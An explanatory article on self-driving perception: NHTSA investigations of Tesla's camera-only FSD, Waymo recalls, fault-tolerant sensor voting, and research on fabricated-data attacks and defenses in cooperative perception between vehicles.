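The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars can do this. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

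NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A car traveling at 30 m/s covers 45 m in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to start braking. Tesla's records include further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

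These were integrity failures, and the record so far points to the cameras' limits and to the software that should have detected those limits. FSD uses only cameras, so fusion can't be at fault. NHTSA has not made a final finding of a defect, and its summary doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Radar would probably have detected some of the vehicles ahead, but the car would also have had to act on the readings.

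Tesla has since updated the system that detects poor visibility, and by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also described a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare. The method may help when glare leaves some usable detail in the camera's raw data, but it can't recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

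In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded more documents from Tesla, including everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers that document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, though the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers had found. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla had until August 12 to reply.

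### Sudden braking after Tesla removed radar

Another investigation concerned phantom braking, in which cars slow down for no visible reason. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, NHTSA received 107 complaints in three months around the start of 2022, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, and the increase followed the removal of radar.

NHTSA opened its investigation into unexpected braking in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts reports about 25,900 vehicles, or 3.7% of the 695,000 investigated. A typical complaint described a vehicle slowing by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions.

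NHTSA also found that some of Tesla's data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but it did not name that change as the cause. The surge in complaints began in November 2021, about six months after Tesla started building cars without radar, and coincided with a recall and press coverage that may have prompted owners to report. A plausible explanation is that cameras misread shadows, which radar doesn't register, but this is an inference because NHTSA's summary doesn't trace individual incidents to a sensor or a stage of the software.

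In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce false braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. This suggests that better software can reduce false braking without radar, although owners may also have stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because it had seen little danger to drivers, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

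TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns a more serious problem that has since come to light, in which cars stopped completely on freeways before the crashes. The cars in the complaints NHTSA examined slowed but did not stop, so the two problems may have different causes.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have hit obstacles despite carrying three kinds of sensor. The company's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions with the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. It issued another recall that June after a car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. According to the filing, the software had rated the pole as unlikely to cause much damage, and the map lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. Neither explanation involves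 the sensors or a conflict between them. Sensing more plausibly contributed to the collisions with gates and chains that led to a 2025 recall, because thin barriers return few LiDAR points.

The 2026 recalls involved cars driving where they should not have. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The software could not recognize the closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

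The problem persisted, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Days later the company announced two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that Waymo had no final fix.

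These accounts describe a failure to interpret the scene or respond to it. A closed lane can look like clear road to a LiDAR, and the car has to understand the cones and signs to know that the lane is closed. The recalls therefore give some support to Elluswamy's "AI problem" argument, at least for this kind of error. They don't support Musk's explanation of Waymo's trouble on highways, because none of the accounts attributes that trouble to disagreement between sensors. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, sees the same weakness in both companies' cars, which don't reliably recognize unusual situations.

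### Why crash rates don't settle the dispute

The two companies' cars differ in much more than their sensors.

| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla cars with supervised FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | cameras, LiDAR, radar | cameras | cameras |
| Detailed maps | yes | no | no |
| Human driver | none | none on driverless trips | always responsible |
| Approximate fleet | 4,500 | 1,000 | 3.2 million |
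| Driverless miles by August 2026 | 220 million | 380,000 | none |

The estimate of 1,000 Tesla robotaxis comes from NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), and the mileages come from Carscoops. The two companies' software also differs. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) describes Tesla's system as a single network that drives from camera images, whereas Waymo's also has a separate safety check.

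Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles to give a meaningful crash rate. A fleet with no serious crash in 380,000 miles could still have a true rate as high as one in about 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Having no serious crash in 220 million miles would lower that limit to one in 73 million.

Supervised FSD covers far more distance, but its crash rate measures the driver and the software together, since an attentive driver prevents crashes that the software would have caused. Drivers can also switch the system off when conditions get difficult, which leaves the system with the easier miles. Waymo also limits where its cars drive. It chooses the cities it serves and has kept its cars off freeways since the November recall.

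NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to underreport crashes in poor visibility. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such cases.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test would vary the sensors and keep everything else the same. One company could equip a fleet with cameras, LiDAR and radar, and train one version of its software on all three and another on the cameras alone. The camera version would need its own training because detectors trained on both LiDAR and images can fail badly without the LiDAR, which would make cameras look worse than they are. Both versions would need the same maps, and the company would assign them at random to similar cars and routes, with safety drivers on board.

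The test should count dangerous errors, including missed obstacles and needless braking, rather than wait for fatal crashes. Suppose one version makes such an error every 100,000 miles and the other makes them half as often. Each would need to drive about 4.6 million miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fatal crashes happen roughly once every 100 million miles on US roads, so detecting a halving from that rate would take about 4.6 billion miles per version.

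Replaying recorded drives through both versions would be cheaper and would show which objects each one misses in the same fog or glare. But as Waymo points out, recorded traffic doesn't react to what the car does, so comparing crashes would also require a simulator with traffic that reacts.

Tesla may already hold useful data from 2021, when it had similar cars with and without radar. NHTSA's July request covers tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, comparisons between versions of the system, and monthly mileage for each driving mode.

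## Outvoting a bad sensor, within a car and between cars

When two sensors disagree, a car often can't tell which one is wrong. With more sensors it can take a vote, and there are proven limits on how many sensors can be bad before the vote becomes unreliable.

### Marzullo's method

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports a range instead of a single value, and a working sensor's range always contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method outputs the span from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f ranges.

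Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, and at most one is faulty. They report 9–11 m, 10–12 m and 20–22 m. The true distance must lie in at least two of these ranges, so it is between 10 and 11 m. The third sensor must be faulty, because its range doesn't overlap that interval. Averaging the three midpoints would give 14 m, which is outside every range.

With only the first and third sensors, n − f is 1, so any point in either range could be right. When two sensors conflict, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from their readings alone. The method always outputs an unbroken span, so the answer becomes 9–22 m, including the gap between the ranges.

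A wide range can still be useful. In Marzullo's example of a pressure vessel, the relief valve opens if any pressure in the range is too high, even though this sometimes opens it unnecessarily. A car could likewise brake as if the obstacle were 9 m away.

### How many faulty sensors are too many?

As long as no more than f sensors are faulty, the span contains the true value. How wide it can get depends on the share of faulty sensors:

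- With fewer than a third faulty, the span is never wider than the range of some working sensor.
- With fewer than half faulty, it is never wider than the widest range reported, which may come from a faulty sensor.
- With half or more faulty, it can be arbitrarily wide.

The first two limits differ because a faulty sensor may report a range that is far too wide. If two working sensors report 9–11 m and 10.9–12.9 m and a faulty one reports 0–100 m, the combined range is 9–12.9 m, almost twice as wide as either working sensor's range. A fourth sensor reporting 10–12 m narrows the combined range to 10–12 m. If the system knows how wide a working sensor's range can be, it can discard the 0–100 m range, and three sensors are enough. If faulty sensors always shut down in a way the system can detect, one working sensor is enough.

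*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well in a simulation with ten sensors when up to a third of them were faulty.

### Systems that change over time

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived a similar limit for a moving system. Their attacker controls q sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. The system follows known linear rules without noise. Software can work out its true state from T successive readings only if, for every z other than zero,

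|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

z is the difference between two possible starting states, A moves the state forward one step, and C converts the state into sensor readings. "Supp" is the set of sensors whose readings differ. In words, any two different starting states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the T steps.

To see why, suppose that two states give different readings on only two sensors and the attacker controls one of them. The first state with sensor 1 falsified can then produce the same readings as the second state with sensor 2 falsified.

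No system can tolerate attacks on half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate the maximum number below that limit, which is one sensor out of three or two out of five. But "almost all" is a mathematical statement about randomly chosen systems, and real sensor layouts can be exceptions.

A car moving at constant speed along a straight road can tolerate one compromised sensor if it has three sensors that measure its position. Even if two possible states start at the same position with different speeds, all three sensors soon show different positions. If a speedometer replaces one of the position sensors, the car can't correct even one attack. Two states with the same speed but positions 5 m apart differ only in the two position readings, so if those readings disagree by 5 m, the car can't tell which one is right.

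Baidu Apollo's position filter has a similar layout. Two sources measure the car's position, and motion sensors measure only changes in it. The car also has its previous position estimate, which the condition doesn't account for, but errors in the motion data soon accumulate.

Even when the condition holds, the ideal method for finding the true state takes too much computing for large systems, because it looks for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method, but it may tolerate fewer attacks.

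### Why a camera and a LiDAR can't simply vote

These results don't carry over directly to a car's cameras and LiDAR. The two sensors measure only partly the same things, and a vote on distance needs several sensors that measure distance well. Adding radar helps less than the count of three suggests. Suppose a pedestrian is 21 m away, and the sensors report these ranges:

- camera: 14–26 m
- radar: 20.5–21.5 m
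- LiDAR, which is faulty: 22.4–23.6 m

If one sensor may be faulty, Marzullo's method gives an interval of 20.5–23.6 m. The camera's interval is wide enough to overlap both of the others, so it can't be used to tell which of them is wrong.

Many perception failures also concern whether an object exists at all, and Marzullo notes that the method doesn't yet cover sensors that give yes-or-no answers.

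Learned fusion adds another difficulty because a neural network's confidence score is not an error bound. A score of 0.9 for a box doesn't guarantee that the object lies within any particular distance of it. Late fusion keeps the detections separate, but someone would still have to establish how wrong each detector can be, including under attack.

Finally, the guarantees hold only if at most f sensors are faulty. Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently, but a common cause can make more than f of them fail at once.

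### Sharing perception between cars

Other cars can give a car more sources to compare. In shared perception, also called collaborative or cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange LiDAR points, neural-network features or finished detections by radio. This lets a car detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but it also exposes the car to false data from others. Authenticating the messages doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can be a legitimate member of the network who alters the data before sending it.

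Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested such attacks in simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to add a nonexistent car at a chosen spot or hide a real one. The researchers also built CAD, a defense in which each car shares a map of the ground marked as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car raises an alarm if a detected object stands on ground marked free or if an area marked occupied has no detected object. The last column gives false alarms across the whole scene.

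| Shared data | Attack | Attack success | Attacks CAD detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | add a car | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| LiDAR points | hide a car | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Features | add a car | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Features | hide a car | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Detections | add a car | 98.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% |
| Detections | hide a car | 0.3% | – | – |

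The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, higher than any of these. The last two rows show the effect of accepting a detection from any one car. An attacker can easily invent an object but can hardly hide a real one, because an honest car that detects it will still report it.

The attacks on features were white-box, which is realistic here because the cars usually run the same model, so the attacker has a copy. *CP-Guard+* (2025) notes that simpler black-box attacks work less well on shared features, because features from honest cars dilute the false ones.

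The researchers also replayed recordings from three real cars at a test site, with fabricated data added. Baidu Apollo stopped for a nonexistent car in one scenario and reported a collision with a hidden car in another. CAD raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before each collision or hard stop. It was less reliable for small objects, with a false-alarm rate about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars.

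### ROBOSAC and the receiving car's own view

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, present a defense called ROBOSAC that relies on the receiving car's own sensors instead of a majority vote. The car detects objects first from its own data, then again with data from a random group of partners added. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise it tries another group, and if every attempt fails, it uses only its own data.

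With one attacker among five partners, 4 of the 10 possible groups of three contain no attacker. Seven random picks therefore include at least one of these groups with probability 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%. In the tests, seven picks were always enough.

| Data used | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All five partners, all honest | 0.813 |
| ROBOSAC, three partners, up to seven attempts | 0.773 |
| The car's own data only | 0.635 |
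| All five partners, one attacking, no defense | 0.397 |

These scores come from one scene of 100 frames. They show that sharing data without a defense can be much worse than not sharing it. ROBOSAC kept most of the benefit of sharing, and it could still find an honest partner when four of the five partners were attackers.

Later defenses look for other signs of false data. *CP-Guard* (2024) checks partners in groups and keeps dividing any group that fails, so it doesn't require knowing the share of attackers in advance. LUCIA (2025) gives less weight to cars whose features differ from the others'. *GCP* (2025) also uses partners' earlier messages.

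### Lies too small to notice

Li and colleagues assumed that an attack would greatly change the detections. They warned that a subtler one might get past ROBOSAC, though they knew of none at the time. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) built one that shifts the apparent position of a real car instead of adding or removing a car.

In tests on single frames, the attack moved the detected box close to the chosen position in 75% to 94% of cases. Over several frames, shifts of at most 0.5 m can make a car in the next lane seem to be moving into the victim's lane. In a driving simulator, this caused needless braking in 9 of 12 scenarios. When the attack instead shifted an approaching car's detected box away, it increased the collision risk in 4 of 10 scenarios.

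Existing defenses, including CAD, ROBOSAC and LUCIA, detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m², so it can miss a car shifted by 1 m, which still mostly overlaps its true position. LUCIA compares whole feature maps of about 140,000 cells, and the attack changes only about 400 of them. The attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

The researchers' own defense, which compares features only around objects that could affect the car's path, detected 58% to 84% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is a large improvement, but a car making ten independent checks a second would still raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

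An attacker can also hide one serious lie among many true reports. Suppose the attacker's car reports 19 objects correctly and one falsely in every frame. After ten frames, 190 of its 200 reports are true, so a trust score based on all of them is about 95%. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the share of true reports stays the same.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SABER, which also keeps separate scores for individual objects when a car's reports about them are persistently suspicious. The lowest of these scores limits how much the car is trusted overall. In the example, the car's record for the object it misreported would be ten false reports out of ten. For attacks that invented objects in feature-level fusion, SABER's detection rate was up to 96 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's and up to 67 points higher than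 LUCIA's, with fewer false alarms.

### Colluding cars

For majority voting to work, malicious cars must make up fewer than half of the cars that can observe the disputed spot, not just fewer than half of the network. If two of ten cars are malicious, but only those two and one honest car can see a junction, the malicious cars outvote the honest one two to one. The CAD paper acknowledges that majority voting has limited value when honest cars are outnumbered. In its tests, a second attacker lowered CAD's detection rate by an average of 5%.

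Even a single attacker can get around some voting schemes by sending false data only to the victim. The other cars never receive the data, so they can't vote against it.

ROBOSAC doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need the receiving car to be sound. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defense for networks in which every car but one may be compromised, possibly including the receiving car. Voting can't guarantee a correct answer in such a network, so a defense has to use something else, such as traces that the attack leaves in the data. *GLST* (2026) argues that defenses relying on a single kind of evidence may fail when several attackers cooperate and imitate normal features. SABER's designers assumed only one attacker, so their results don't cover collusion.

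### An object that only one honest car can see

Suppose one car reports a pedestrian behind a parked van, where no other car can see. The other cars have no reports of their own to compare with this one, so they may be wrong whether they accept it or ignore it.

CAD can't detect false data about a place that no uncompromised car observes. Such places were rare in its simulations, where the uncompromised cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, but shared perception is most useful for hidden places.

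SABER weights its evidence about a disputed object by |2q − 1|, where q is the probability that the object exists, based on other cars' reports. If no other car can see the spot, q stays at 0.5 and the weight is zero. This part of SABER then doesn't penalize an honest car for a report that nobody can confirm, but it also can't detect a false report.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes attackers who exploit this by sending false data only about areas the victim's car can't check. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks less dangerous because hidden areas tend to be farther away. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 m from the victim. But distance gives little protection at a junction. In a simulated left turn, Liu and colleagues erased an oncoming vehicle from the victim's detections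 when the victim could barely see it, and the two collided.

Defenses can also penalize an honest car. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed physical objects that LiDAR detectors find from some directions but miss from others. When an honest car misses an object that the other cars report, the defense treats the honest car as unreliable. In up to 88% of scenarios, defenses flagged that car or reduced its influence, although nobody had sent false data. If only that car could see a pedestrian, the others could then miss the pedestrian. The researchers partly fixed the problem by leaving disputed areas out of the trust calculation, which made the attack 35% to 100% less successful.

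Filtering can make detection worse even without an attack. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) found that two trust filters lowered average precision by 0.13 to 0.21 when no attacker was present, mostly by suppressing useful data from honest cars. Corrupting one partner's features without any filter lowered it by only 0.007, because the other viewpoints outweighed the bad data. But that corruption was not designed to cause detection errors, so the comparison doesn't show that cars can do without a defense.

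Roadside sensors could cover places that cars can't see. In the same study, a trust score based on roadside data distinguished good partners from bad ones better than a score based on the car's own view (0.785 against 0.685, where 0.5 is chance). If no roadside sensor or other car can see behind the van, the receiving car can still slow down until its own sensors can.
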